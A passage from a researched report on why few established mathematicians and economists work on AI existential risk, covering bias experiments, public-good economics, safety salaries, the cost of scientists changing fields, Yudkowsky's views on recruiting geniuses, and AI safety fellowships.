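| City comparison | Median chance needed for top priority | 20% | 9.5% |
| City comparison | Average priority score | +0.54 | +0.64 |
| Expected value lesson | Median chance needed for top priority | 22% | 20% |
| Expected value lesson | Median estimate of the actual chance | 12% | 5% |
| Expected value lesson | Average priority score | −0.68 | −0.69 |

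The city comparison halved the threshold, but neither treatment measurably changed the priority scores. The lesson partly backfired by lowering people's estimates of the risk, so that more of them put it below their own threshold.

The thresholds are good evidence of scope neglect about extinction. Humanity is about 8,000 times as large as a city of one million. Judging by expected deaths, even someone who would prioritise saving the city only if its destruction were certain should prioritise preventing extinction at a chance of about 0.01%. Among participants who had just thought about the city, the median threshold for extinction was still 9.5%.

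Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their results only partly support this. The two control groups differed by 1.2 points on the same scale, about twelve times the effect of the city comparison. The experiments asked their questions in different orders, which may have mattered more than either treatment. The studies also sampled the general public, so they can't show why a particular mathematician or economist works on something else.

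*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, suggests a cause that involves no mistake. In its model, people who accept that extinction is more likely become more impatient, because they may not be around to enjoy distant benefits. Someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction each year should value a benefit due in twenty years about 18% less than if there were no risk, since $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. Long-term investment then looks less attractive, including investment in preventing extinction. However, a higher risk also leaves more to prevent, which makes investing in prevention more attractive. The idea is only theoretical so far, and the model doesn't show whether people told of a higher risk do become more impatient.

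### What one essay can do

Scott Alexander (2016), in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, tested how much the argument persuades readers. He gave readers of his blog one of five essays, chosen by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI is dangerous, and the fifth was about whether we live in a simulation. Concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and about two thirds of the effect remained a month later. The four AI essays did about equally well, and all did better than the fifth.

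The effect is clearer than the one Field found, and the group was much larger (3,627 people took the first survey and 2,347 the second). But these readers already liked Alexander's writing, and 60% knew the debate fairly well. Most could also tell what the essays were meant to convince them of, so some of the rise may be politeness.

The readers' doubts were mostly about facts. After reading, they gave an average of 7.3 out of 10 to the claim that human-level AI would become superintelligent within thirty years, but only 5.9 to the claim that anyone would build human-level AI before 2100. A commenter who searched the data found only four people who gave the maximum score to the claims that such AI would arrive, be hostile and defeat humans, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2. The commenter didn't say how many people had accepted all three claims, but this kind of indifference was evidently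 rare among the blog's readers.

### What colleagues might think

An able person may also find the argument convincing but worry about looking foolish. Alexander recalled that in about 2007 most people told him to come back when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed it. Yann LeCun later described questions about superintelligence as "so far out that we can write science fiction about it" while he was running Facebook's AI laboratory. An academic may not want colleagues to think that a film inspired a research proposal. Fear of embarrassment is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is a handful of remarks. Researchers could easily test it, for example by giving scientists the same argument with and without a mention of *The Terminator*.

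Earlier failures in AI gave researchers who remembered them another reason to avoid talk of superintelligence, whether hopeful or fearful. LeCun wrote in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". Each time, the systems fell short of the promises and funders lost interest. These failures are well documented, but their effect on what researchers say about risk is a guess. The memory should also matter less now, since the forecasters of 2022 underestimated AI's progress.

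A third social explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each thinks the others do not. Yudkowsky illustrates it with an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room. Of the people who were alone, 75% left to report it, compared with only 10% of those who were with two actors who ignored it. People look to each other for signs of alarm while trying to appear calm themselves, so they all see others who look calm.

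In a hypothetical department of 100 AI researchers, 40 are privately worried about AI risk. Five of them speak up regardless, but the other 35 will do so only after seeing that at least 20 colleagues share the worry. They see only five, so they stay silent. If an anonymous poll showed that 40 were worried, the 35 would speak up too, without anyone having changed their mind about AI.

Some testimony suggests that AI research was like this in 2015. Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) collected statements from ten prominent researchers who expected or feared superhuman AI, and added the pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. One of the ten, Stuart Russell, reported that senior people who had never voiced concern in public were privately coming to think the issue was serious. Another, Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, prefaced his views by saying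 he was "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". This testimony cannot show how common private worry was, because Alexander chose people who had made such statements, and worried colleagues were perhaps more likely than unworried ones to confide in Russell.

A proper test would ask researchers both what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. In the nearest result, from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated rather than underestimated how worried the others were. But the participants had agreed to spend months discussing existential risk, so they may have differed from people in a typical computer science department.

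Alexander also found the two camps closer than the press suggested. LeCun said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and far off, people still needed to think about it and design precautions. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom newspapers also quoted as a sceptic, thought even a small chance justified some effort. In Alexander's view, most people on both sides wanted a few bright researchers to begin preliminary work, and disagreed about how soon more was needed. He sympathised with the worried side and had reason to play down the differences, but the quotations support his view that some people who seemed to dismiss the argument were only putting it off.

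Public silence became much harder to maintain in May 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed the statement whose wording the polls later used. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. After that, hardly any AI researcher could suppose that no respected colleague was worried. If fear of colleagues' opinions had been the main obstacle to safety work, that work should have grown quickly afterwards, and the jump in safety papers at the leading conferences in 2024 suggests it did. But researchers also had capable new chatbots to study in those years, and nobody can separate the two causes using paper counts alone.

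### Biases that favour belief

Sceptics have their own list of biases, and some are just as plausible. One is self-importance. A good mathematician or programmer may already have money, interesting work and respect. If AI risk is real, the same skills might also save humanity, which gives this person a motive to find the argument convincing. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of speakers in the debate, includes one who traces talk of existential risk to status anxiety among prominent male scientists, who are used to being the cleverest person present. The speaker is speculating about other people's motives and has no measurements to support the claim.

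Language may be another reason. Saying that a chess program "wants" to win suggests a creature with desires, while saying that it picks the moves with the highest scores describes the same machine without suggesting any. A reader used to the first way of talking may find it too easy to imagine a machine that wants to escape. But the program does the same thing under either description, so an argument about dangerous behaviour is unaffected by the change in wording if it depends only on which actions a system will choose.

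Anchoring, the pull of whatever number someone hears first, has better experimental support. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65 and then guessed the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median guess was 25 for those who saw 15 and 45 for those who saw 65. A newcomer who first hears that the risk from AI is 10% may adjust downwards, but not far enough. Notation could add to this, because writers readily use powers of ten for the number of future lives but give risks in percentages. A percentage with thirty zeros after the decimal point looks absurd even if it is correct. Experiments have shown that anchoring is real, but we can only guess whether it explains anyone's estimate of AI risk.

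Some of the biases Yudkowsky lists could lead people to either overestimate or underestimate the risk. People tend to overestimate the chance that several likely things will all happen. For example, seven independent events with a 90% chance each will all occur only 48% of the time. This bias would make a long chain of reasoning that ends in catastrophe look too convincing. People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen, which would make them too relaxed about a catastrophe with many possible causes. Yudkowsky admits that he once gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, a forecast he later came to regard as "complete gibberish".

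Fiction could also push people either way. It may make the danger look childish, but two speakers in *Why They Disagree* argue that a century of stories about robot takeovers has taught people to expect one. Religious and other beliefs about the end of the world may matter too, since about a third of Americans expect it in their lifetime. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, the psychologist Matthew Billet says such beliefs significantly influence how people respond to major threats. They could make people more willing to accept a warning about AI, or make prevention seem pointless.

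### Why bias cannot decide the question

Suppose that scope neglect and embarrassment are so strong that 90% of people would dismiss AI risk if it were real, and 95% would dismiss it if it were not. Bayes' rule gives the effect of learning that one person, chosen at random, has dismissed it:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{dismissal} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{dismissal} \mid \text{not real})} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{0.90}{0.95}.$$

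Someone who had put the risk at 10% would now put it at about 9.5%, because a strongly biased person's dismissal is nearly worthless as evidence against the danger. That doesn't make it evidence for the danger. Likewise, if self-importance would have led someone to believe in the danger whether or not it was real, their belief is nearly worthless as evidence for it, but isn't evidence against it. A proven bias is a reason to give someone's opinion less weight, and the probability then has to be estimated from other evidence.

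Some of the literature tries to explain scepticism about AI risk without first showing that the sceptics are wrong. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) classifies kinds of this scepticism, compares them with other scientific scepticism and suggests ways to reduce them among AI researchers. Reducing scepticism makes sense only if the sceptics are wrong, and a study of its causes can't establish that. Writers can also choose fairly freely from many biases, so they can find one that fits any opponent. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) chose biases by "perceived relevance to alignment" and noted that a comprehensive review and classification of biases did not yet exist.

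Readers of Alexander's 2015 post ran into the same difficulty. One objected that AI researchers' belief in superintelligence is no surprise, because people who believe in it are more likely to enter the field. Alexander replied that anyone who distrusts AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant has nobody left to trust. Another reader answered that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, and people would then have to judge the arguments directly.

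Yudkowsky ends his chapter by advising readers to find an opponent's factual errors before diagnosing the psychology behind them. For example, Thorstad objects that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Whether Thorstad dislikes science fiction has no bearing on that claim, and the way to test it is to measure how much effort each new advance in AI takes.

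## What draws able analysts to other work?

A person can accept that AI risk deserves attention and still have good reasons to work on something else. The work needs funding, and a mathematician or economist who leaves a familiar subject gives up the benefit of skills that took years to build. Economists have measured how much scientists lose by making such moves, mostly among medical researchers. There is less evidence on the other incentives.

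### Who gains from safety, and who pays

Research that lowers the risk of a global catastrophe makes eight billion people slightly safer, whether or not they helped to pay for it. Economists call this a public good, because one person's protection takes nothing from anyone else's and nobody can be excluded from it. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), by the Harvard Business School economist Kyle Myers, gives a similar reason for governments to fund basic research. Firms find it hard to capture the full value of their discoveries, so they do less of this research than would be best for society.

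The logarithmic formula, under which one more person adds $k/n$ and the right size for the field is $k/c$, gives an idea of how large the shortfall could be. Let $c$ now be what one person costs to employ. An employer that receives only a share $s$ of the benefit gains $sk/n$ from one more person, and stops hiring at

$$n = s \times \frac{k}{c}.$$

If $s$ is 1%, the field reaches 1% of its right size. Adding employers does not help if each looks after only its own interests, because once the employer with the largest share has stopped hiring, the others would gain even less from an extra person.

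The same reasoning applies to countries. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so a government that cared only about Americans would spend roughly 4% of the right amount, or somewhat more if the benefit is measured by what people can pay. But 4% of a large sum may still be large, and even a tiny cut in Americans' risk of death would justify a $1 billion programme. The public-good argument explains why a rich country would spend too little, but a country that spends almost nothing must also doubt the danger or the remedies.

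Companies capture more of the benefit of some kinds of safety work than of others. A chatbot that follows instructions and refuses to help criminals is a better product, and it helps its maker avoid lawsuits. A method for controlling a superintelligent machine brings in no revenue until somebody is close to building one. This may partly explain why so few of the safety papers Silva and Oduro collected were mainly about uncooperative AI systems and similar dangers.

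The economist Daron Acemoglu has modelled a related problem, which Myers (2024) sets out in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides. A scientist divides one unit of time between a technology that people will buy now and an alternative that nobody will buy unless demand shifts later, which happens with probability $p$. Spending a share $x$ of the time on the first technology improves it with probability $h(x)$. With probability $v$, a rival overtakes the scientist before the later period. Leaving out a constant, the scientist's expected reward is

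$$h(x)\bigl[1 + (1-v)(1-p)\bigr] + h(1-x)\,(1-v)\,p.$$

The first technology pays at once and may pay again later, while the alternative pays only if demand shifts and no rival has overtaken it. If $p$ is one half and there are no rivals, a success in the alternative is worth a third as much to the scientist as a success in the first technology. That falls to about 5% if a rival is 90% likely to overtake it.

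It makes no difference to society who wins, because the rival builds on the earlier improvement. Society would therefore do best with more people working on the alternative than the market would put there, and the gap widens as competition gets stronger. Learning to control machines that do not exist yet fits Acemoglu's description of the alternative quite well, though his model is not about AI. But Myers points out that scientists who are stuck in an unfashionable subject, or who hold unusual beliefs about the future, keep working on things that nobody will buy yet. Much of the early work on AI risk probably came from people with such beliefs.

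### Pay at METR, the labs and the universities

Donors have paid for some of what the market would not, and at least one organisation now says it has more money than it can use. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, refuses money from frontier labs and their employees but accepts computing power from the companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in August 2026 that it was short of talent, not funding. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* relays her remarks and reports that METR had about 35 employees, advertised salaries of up to $503,000 and later secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. That sum would pay all 35 people the top salary for four years if METR had no other costs.

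Barnes wanted a team many times larger, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a fuller Chinese account of the same interview. Her colleague Neev Parikh said that the shortage already limited the questions METR could study, especially those about how models reason internally, and that he would be very happy to see the field grow tenfold.

METR's complaint that it lacks people rather than money is more credible than usual, because a charity that wanted donations would be unlikely to say it had enough money. But a staff shortage is always a shortage of people who meet the employer's standards and will accept its terms. METR's president, Chris Painter, said that its pay was close to that of the AI companies but did not include shares. That could be a large difference, since investors had valued Anthropic at up to $950 billion by the spring. METR could lower its standards, which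 might damage its work, or try to match the value of the shares, which would quickly use up $71 million.

Hiring can also move people around the field without enlarging it. A METR staff member wrote in an online discussion that they watch for this when hiring, because they do not want to take people away from other good work. One unconvinced reader recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had already spent four to eight years around AI safety, and thought many of them would otherwise be doing related work.

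Safety researchers at the best-funded employers do not seem to earn less than the people who make models more capable. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) advertises a research post at $285,548 to $503,116. In May 2026 OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher to study the dangers of AI systems that improve themselves. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* describes this as the pay of a senior machine-learning engineer at a frontier lab. Trading firms recruit from the same pool of mathematicians, and Jane Street has advertised base salaries of about $300,000 to new graduates. The advertisements do not include bonuses and shares, which could change how these employers rank.

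The large pay gap is between all of these employers and the universities. Celia Ford, in Hashim's newsletter *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026), gives median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000 for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. If mathematics professors earn similar salaries, one who moved to METR or to a lab's safety team would get a very large rise. Low pay in AI risk work therefore cannot explain why professors stay at universities, though it may explain why an engineer with a lucrative offer turns down a small charity.

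Part of the explanation is that academics accept lower pay for freedom. Scott Stern tested this in 2004, in a paper called *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, by comparing several job offers made to the same person, so that differences in ability could not distort the result. In Myers's summary of Stern's model, a scientist of ability $\gamma$ gets a wage of

$$w = \gamma + \gamma\,(\phi\beta - \alpha)$$

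in a job with a scientific orientation, and $\gamma$ in any other. Here $\beta$ is what the firm earns from the science, $\phi$ is the share of it that goes to the scientist and $\alpha$ is the scientist's taste for doing science. The scientific job pays less whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\phi\beta$. Stern found that it did pay less. Someone who has already given up income to choose their own questions is a poor target for an offer of more income and less choice.

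Ford thinks access to unreleased models, which nobody outside a lab can examine, may tempt academics even more than money. In 2026, the economists Charles Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas each joined either the Anthropic Institute or Google DeepMind. Jones, who had calculated how much of GDP to spend on AI risk, left Stanford to do so. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin also went to DeepMind. Joe Carlsmith, whose six-step argument Open Philanthropy sent out for review, works at Anthropic.

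Analysts who join AI labs still think about AI, so the number of people in the field doesn't fall. Ford worries about their independence, because some topics will be off limits and people who share an office tend to drift towards the same opinions. She grants that universities have bad incentives too and that lab employees criticise their employers surprisingly openly. But if the outsiders best able to challenge the arguments take jobs inside the field, it becomes harder to answer the complaint that nobody outside it has tried hard enough to break them.

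Status inside the labs may matter as much as salary. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. If engineers see colleagues celebrated for launching a model and ignored for delaying one, the ambitious ones will prefer to launch. But this is one person's account, and he was leaving after a dispute. Promotion records would be better evidence, but the labs do not publish them.

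### The price of changing a scientist's direction

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers measured how much money it takes to change what scientists study. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, usually lets scientists propose their own topics. It also runs competitions on narrow subjects it chooses, such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, with $2–3 million set aside for each. Myers looked at which scientists entered these competitions and how close the subject was to their earlier work. His data ran from 2002 to 2009, according to a summary by ACSH, an American science advocacy group, and he judged closeness by how much of the wording in the NIH's announcement also appeared in the scientist's published abstracts.

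A large sum of money attracts rivals as well as the scientist in question, and the prospect of rivals puts people off. Ignoring this would make money look less effective than it is. Myers therefore began by predicting how many others each scientist would expect to compete against, and then estimated

$$P(\text{enter}) = a + \sigma S + \varphi M + \delta N,$$

where $S$ is the similarity between the subject and the scientist's past work, $M$ is the money on offer and $N$ is the expected number of rivals. Dividing $\sigma$ by $\varphi$ gives the extra money needed to make up for each unit of lost similarity. The resulting elasticity was about 0.1, meaning that 1% more money buys a change of direction of roughly 0.1%.

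Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprints the abstract of an earlier version, which says that a shift of one standard deviation takes four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. In his 2019 article, Myers estimated that a 30% change costs about $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. The figures are consistent. Quadrupling the funding is an increase of 300%, which produces a 30% change at an elasticity of 0.1, and an extra $1 million a year comes to $4 million over a typical four-year grant.

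A 30% change is also less dramatic than it sounds. ACSH gives the example of a researcher who switches from a vaccine for one virus to a vaccine for another, using the same animals and approach.

When scientists decided whether to enter a competition, its similarity to their earlier work mattered far more than the money it offered. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on the chance of entering as being at the 80th percentile. Most scientists never seriously considered a competition outside their own area, whatever it paid.

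Myers also asked whether the money changed winners' later work. Some proposals of equal quality had different chances of success because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget, which let him separate the effect of winning from the effect of being a better scientist. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject the NIH had chosen. In 2019 he wrote that both effects faded after four to five years, but in his 2024 slides he reports that the changes of direction persist. This matters for grants meant to bring people into AI safety, because a grant achieves much less if it changes someone's work for four years than if it does so for the rest of their career.

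The published paper is more encouraging about value for money, because scientists who entered the targeted competitions seem to have been more productive, perhaps by enough to make up for the extra cost. Myers also says he knows of no major funder that pays scientists simply to change their laboratory's focus. Scientists who switch have to produce results in the new subject from the start, when they are least skilled at it.

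### The pivot penalty

Ryan Hill and colleagues measured how much worse. Their study, *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, appeared in *Nature* in 2025 and covers millions of papers and patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cites with the journals its author had cited in earlier work. If $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ list the number of citations to each journal in the new and the old work, the size of the pivot is

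$$1 - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{|\mathbf{a}|\,|\mathbf{b}|},$$

which is 0 when the mix of journals is the same and 1 when the two lists have no journal in common. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers closest to the author's earlier work, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. Patents showed a similar pattern, and the penalty has grown over the past five decades.

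People may change subject because their old work was going badly, in which case their next papers would have done poorly anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at events that pushed or pulled researchers into new subjects unexpectedly, including the Covid-19 pandemic, and found substantial penalties there too. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of an earlier version, praises the data but says the study explored the benefits of pivoting too little. It also suggests that the timing of rewards, or changes in what journals want, might explain some of the result.

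*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that young people also face the penalty for changing discipline, even though they have little expertise or reputation to lose. Applicants to PhD programmes who want to change discipline do worse at admission. Those who get in are less likely to graduate, and no more likely than others to produce work with exceptional impact.

A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline removed about three quarters of the disadvantage outsiders faced at admission. This evidence is only suggestive, because applicants who can get such a letter may also be better prepared. If the effect is real, much of the early disadvantage arises because selectors cannot tell whether an outsider will be any good, and a short period of work under someone they know, which AI safety fellowships offer, would help.

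### A mathematician thinks about moving

Take a mathematician of 45 who publishes two papers a year and is considering a move to AI safety. Over five years that makes ten papers. With a 7.4% chance of a hit each time, the probability of at least one is

$$1 - (1-0.074)^{10} \approx 54\%,$$

and with a 2.2% chance it is about 20%. Someone who hopes for a better job or a large grant would see that as a serious loss. From society's point of view, the move breaks even if a hit in AI safety is worth 3.4 times as much as a hit in mathematics, because $7.4/2.2 \approx 3.4$. Anyone persuaded by the remark about the Fields Medal will think it is worth far more than that. But the mathematician bears the loss and everyone else shares the gain, which is the public-good problem again on the scale of one career.

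The 20% is probably too low. Hill and colleagues compare each paper with the author's own earlier ones, so the mathematician's fifth paper on AI safety would no longer count as a large pivot, and the worst rate might apply only to the first year or two. A careful person could also start with a problem close to familiar mathematics. But the 20% could also be too high, because the count includes only published papers, and a newcomer may spend two years producing nothing. Citations are an especially poor guide here, since much of the discussion of AI risk happens on web forums, and a decisive argument there might never be cited.

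Myers's dollar figures don't apply well to mathematicians, because a medical laboratory has to buy equipment and retrain staff when it changes direction, while a mathematician mainly needs time. The percentages may be a better guide. For a mathematician with $50,000 a year in research grants, four times the funding is $200,000, which a donor could easily afford. But in Myers's data, four times the funding pays for only a small change, comparable to studying a different virus. Going from number theory to AI safety is a much bigger step. At an elasticity of 0.1, a complete change of subject would take eleven times the usual funding, but this extrapolates far beyond anything Myers observed.

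Myers's medical researchers were applying for research money, which they could not take home. A higher salary is worth more to the person who gets it, so a raise at a lab might attract people whom a grant of the same size would not. But a tenured professor who moved to a lab would give up a job for life, which Myers's researchers did not have to do.

### Yudkowsky on geniuses

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of 43 reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argues that even an unlimited budget would not solve the problem if it were spent on the wrong people. He says funders cannot pay proven geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expect great work on alignment in return.

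A mathematician can check a proof and a programmer can run the code, so in their subjects good work is easy to recognise. Yudkowsky thinks that people who do brilliantly with such quick feedback may do much worse without it. In his view, they also chose a field in which others could see how clever they were, even if humanity needed them more elsewhere. He also argues that whatever ability alignment requires is rare, so most of them will lack it. If they were hired to work on alignment, he thinks, they would not know where the real difficulties are or be able to tell good work from bad, and neither would the people paying them.

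An example with invented numbers shows why the last point matters most. Suppose 1 in 100 proven geniuses has the right ability. A funder interviews 100 of them with a test that passes 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who do not. About 11 people pass, and the chance that any one of them has the ability is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 9.9} \approx 8\%.$$

If the test wrongly passed only 1%, the figure would be 48%. With the weaker test, the funder spends about $54 million on 11 people to get a little less than one good researcher. That might still be a bargain if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky believes, but the funder would not know which of the 11 to listen to.

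Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people in their twenties who are interested in the subject and well read in it have better odds than a random stranger. He sees slightly more hope in promising to pay large sums afterwards to anyone who does good work. This removes the need to predict who will succeed, but he says the judges could not recognise success either. The mathematician of 45 would also have to pay for the move first and hope for a reward later.

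Yudkowsky's list seems inconsistent when it says that in a world likely to survive, half the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment instead, since string theorists are clever people with impressive records. But he means people who are just starting out and who see the danger for themselves. He doubts that anyone who had to wait for a persuasive argument can do the work at all. His only evidence for this severe standard is his own experience. Most scientists who did important work in a field learned from somebody else that the field existed.

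### Would money move Terence Tao?

The usual example in these discussions is Terence Tao, a Fields medallist whom many consider the best living mathematician. In a 2021 online discussion, someone asked Yudkowsky about simply hiring Tao. Yudkowsky answered that MIRI would certainly pay Tao if he turned up wanting to work on the problem, but that every adviser he had asked said nobody can pay people at that level to work on something that does not interest them. He added that MIRI had already verified at length that paying university professors to do so does not work particularly well.

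Others were not convinced. One replied that people like Tao and John von Neumann are very different even from excellent professors, so a failure with professors proves little. They added that von Neumann sometimes did contract work for extraordinary sums, and that with so much money available it made sense to make Tao an offer and see. Another reader couldn't tell whether anyone had asked him. People may have assumed that Tao would have got in touch if he were interested, but that would be a strange assumption when few mathematicians had heard of the organisation.

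Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described telling the mathematician Terence Tao that AI safety was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Hassabis imagined the world's best minds assembling to study AI systems once they began to look dangerous, while the companies paused to let them work. He was describing a plan for later and was not offering Tao a job.

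The advisers' opinion fits Myers's finding that closeness to past work counts for far more than money. It also fits Stern's, since somebody in Tao's position already has complete freedom. But neither study included anyone like Tao. MIRI's experience with professors can't be assessed without knowing which professors it approached, what it offered them and how they replied.

### Theorists who did move

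Scott Aaronson, who studies the limits of quantum computers at the University of Texas at Austin, was an established theorist when he went on leave in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He stayed for about two years, and his best-known result there was a way to mark text written by a language model so that people could detect it later.

A language model gives every possible next word $i$ a probability $p_i$. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key assigns each of those words a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 that looks random, and the program picks the word for which

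$$r_i^{\,1/p_i}$$

is largest. Word $i$ then comes up with probability $p_i$, exactly as before, so the text reads no differently. Somebody who has the key can check whether the chosen words have suspiciously high values of $r_i$, which over a few hundred words would hardly ever happen by accident. By August 2024 OpenAI had a working version but had not released it.

Aaronson's watermarking scheme is elegant, and it shows that a first-rate theorist can become useful in a new subject within months. It also partly supports Yudkowsky, because Aaronson succeeded on a clearly stated question with a checkable answer. That question was about students who cheat and people who spread propaganda, and it has little to do with keeping control of a superintelligent machine.

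Paul Christiano is a stronger counterexample. As a student he shared a best-paper award at a leading conference on theoretical computer science, and in his twenties he turned to alignment. He helped develop a method in which people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and the model is trained to score well with that program. Companies later used it to make chatbots follow instructions. Christiano was young, interested and well read, so he fits the exception Yudkowsky made. But Yudkowsky would not accept the method as a solution, because he argues in *AGI Ruin* that what a system learns while it is harmless may fail once it becomes dangerous. As long as the two sides disagree about what counts as progress, no example can settle whether talent proven in another field carries over to alignment.

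The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to let researchers work on AI risk without moving far from their own fields. Its Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with £15 million, published lists of open problems arranged by discipline, including complexity theory, game theory, economics and cryptography. A complexity theorist can apply to study what a weak judge can learn from two powerful debaters, which is ordinary complexity theory with a new purpose. Myers's results suggest that this should attract more people than money alone, because the new work is more similar to the work they already do. But applicants may bring problems they already like and describe them as alignment. Yudkowsky accused the whole field of this in 2022, when he wrote that most people in it choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. The projects are too recent for anyone to say whether they address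 alignment or only relabel old work.

There seems to be no published count of how many mathematicians have moved into AI safety, or of how many tried it and went back. The well-known cases are people who succeeded or at least became known in the field, so they probably make the move look easier than it is.

### Measured effects and anecdotes

Researchers have measured the effect of only one of these factors, the difficulty of changing subject, in large numbers of scientists, and none of the scientists Myers studied was choosing whether to work on AI risk. The salary figures are reliable enough, but nobody has shown how many more people would join the field if it paid 10% more. The public-good argument is sound economics, but the size of the effect is unmeasured. Yudkowsky bases his view of geniuses on his own judgement and a few conversations. The evidence that labs celebrate launches more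 than caution is testimony from people who work or have worked there.

The measurements give some reason to think that academics are kept away more by the distance between their own field and AI risk than by low pay. METR's unfilled posts at half a million dollars are consistent with this, although METR is one employer and recruits mostly engineers. A funder could test the idea cheaply by writing to a thousand mathematicians. It would offer half of them, chosen at random, a problem restated in the language of their own field, and the other half a general invitation with twice the money. It would then count how many in each group applied and how many were still working on AI risk five years later.

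## What have grants and training programmes changed?

Funders have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on field-building in AI safety, which means using grants, courses, fellowships, conferences and career advice to enlarge the field. They have mostly trained younger people and have rarely tried to recruit established mathematicians. People at the start of their careers now have a clear route into the field, but experienced people are still scarce, and nobody has measured how many of the newcomers would have joined anyway.

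### From Puerto Rico to 2,000 fellows a year

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a young American nonprofit, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. The conference led to an open letter, and later that year the institute gave about $7 million to 37 research projects, most of it from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy started funding the field at about the same time. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, Open Philanthropy gave $1.19 million to technical safety work in 2015, $43.2 million in 2017 and $81.7 million at its peak in 2021. The 2017 total includes a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, so a large budget does not always mean many new researchers.

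FTX's Future Fund gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. When FTX collapsed that November, the grants stopped and some recipients had to return money. Governments began to outspend philanthropists around 2023. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and split its work into 13 funds that take money from several donors.

The dataset lists roughly $764 million in grants, of which $326 million went to field-building, more than any single research topic received. Field-building is a broad category that includes government programmes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which accounts for $159 million of the grants in the dataset.

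Fellowships have become the usual way into the field. A typical one pays a newcomer to spend about three months on a project under an experienced researcher. MATS, the best known, pays $1,250 a week and provides another $2,000 a week for computing, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). MATS's own advertisement, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, reports 446 fellows over four years. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people across all programmes will finish a research fellowship in 2026.

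That is a very large number for a field that McAleese put at 1,100 FTEs in 2025. If 80% of 2,000 fellows found lasting full-time work in the field, it would more than double in a year. Most fellows probably do not get the kind of job McAleese counts. Some fellowships are remote or part-time, and one person can do several. Among 647 alumni of nine of the more advanced fellowships, 21.5% had done at least one other.

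### Thousands of applicants, and places left empty

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026, and about 120 (5.5%) received offers. Anthropic runs its own Fellows Program, which accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. For other programmes, cleverhack repeats acceptance rates of 3–10% for selective full-time ones and about 20% for part-time remote ones, but according to one unpublished count, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

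*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post updated in September 2026, says the programmes have far too little room for everyone who applies. Yet several of them don't fill all their places. In a comment on Thomas-Walters's article, an organiser at ML4Good, which runs short training courses, explained how this happens. If 100 people apply for 25 places and only 15 meet a fixed standard, the course rejects 85 people and leaves ten places empty.

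Low acceptance rates also exaggerate how many people the field turns away. If 1,000 people apply to the same five programmes, and each programme has 50 places, every programme accepts 5% of its applicants. But 250 people, or 25%, get a place somewhere. People also try again the following year. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the 2,200 had applied before.

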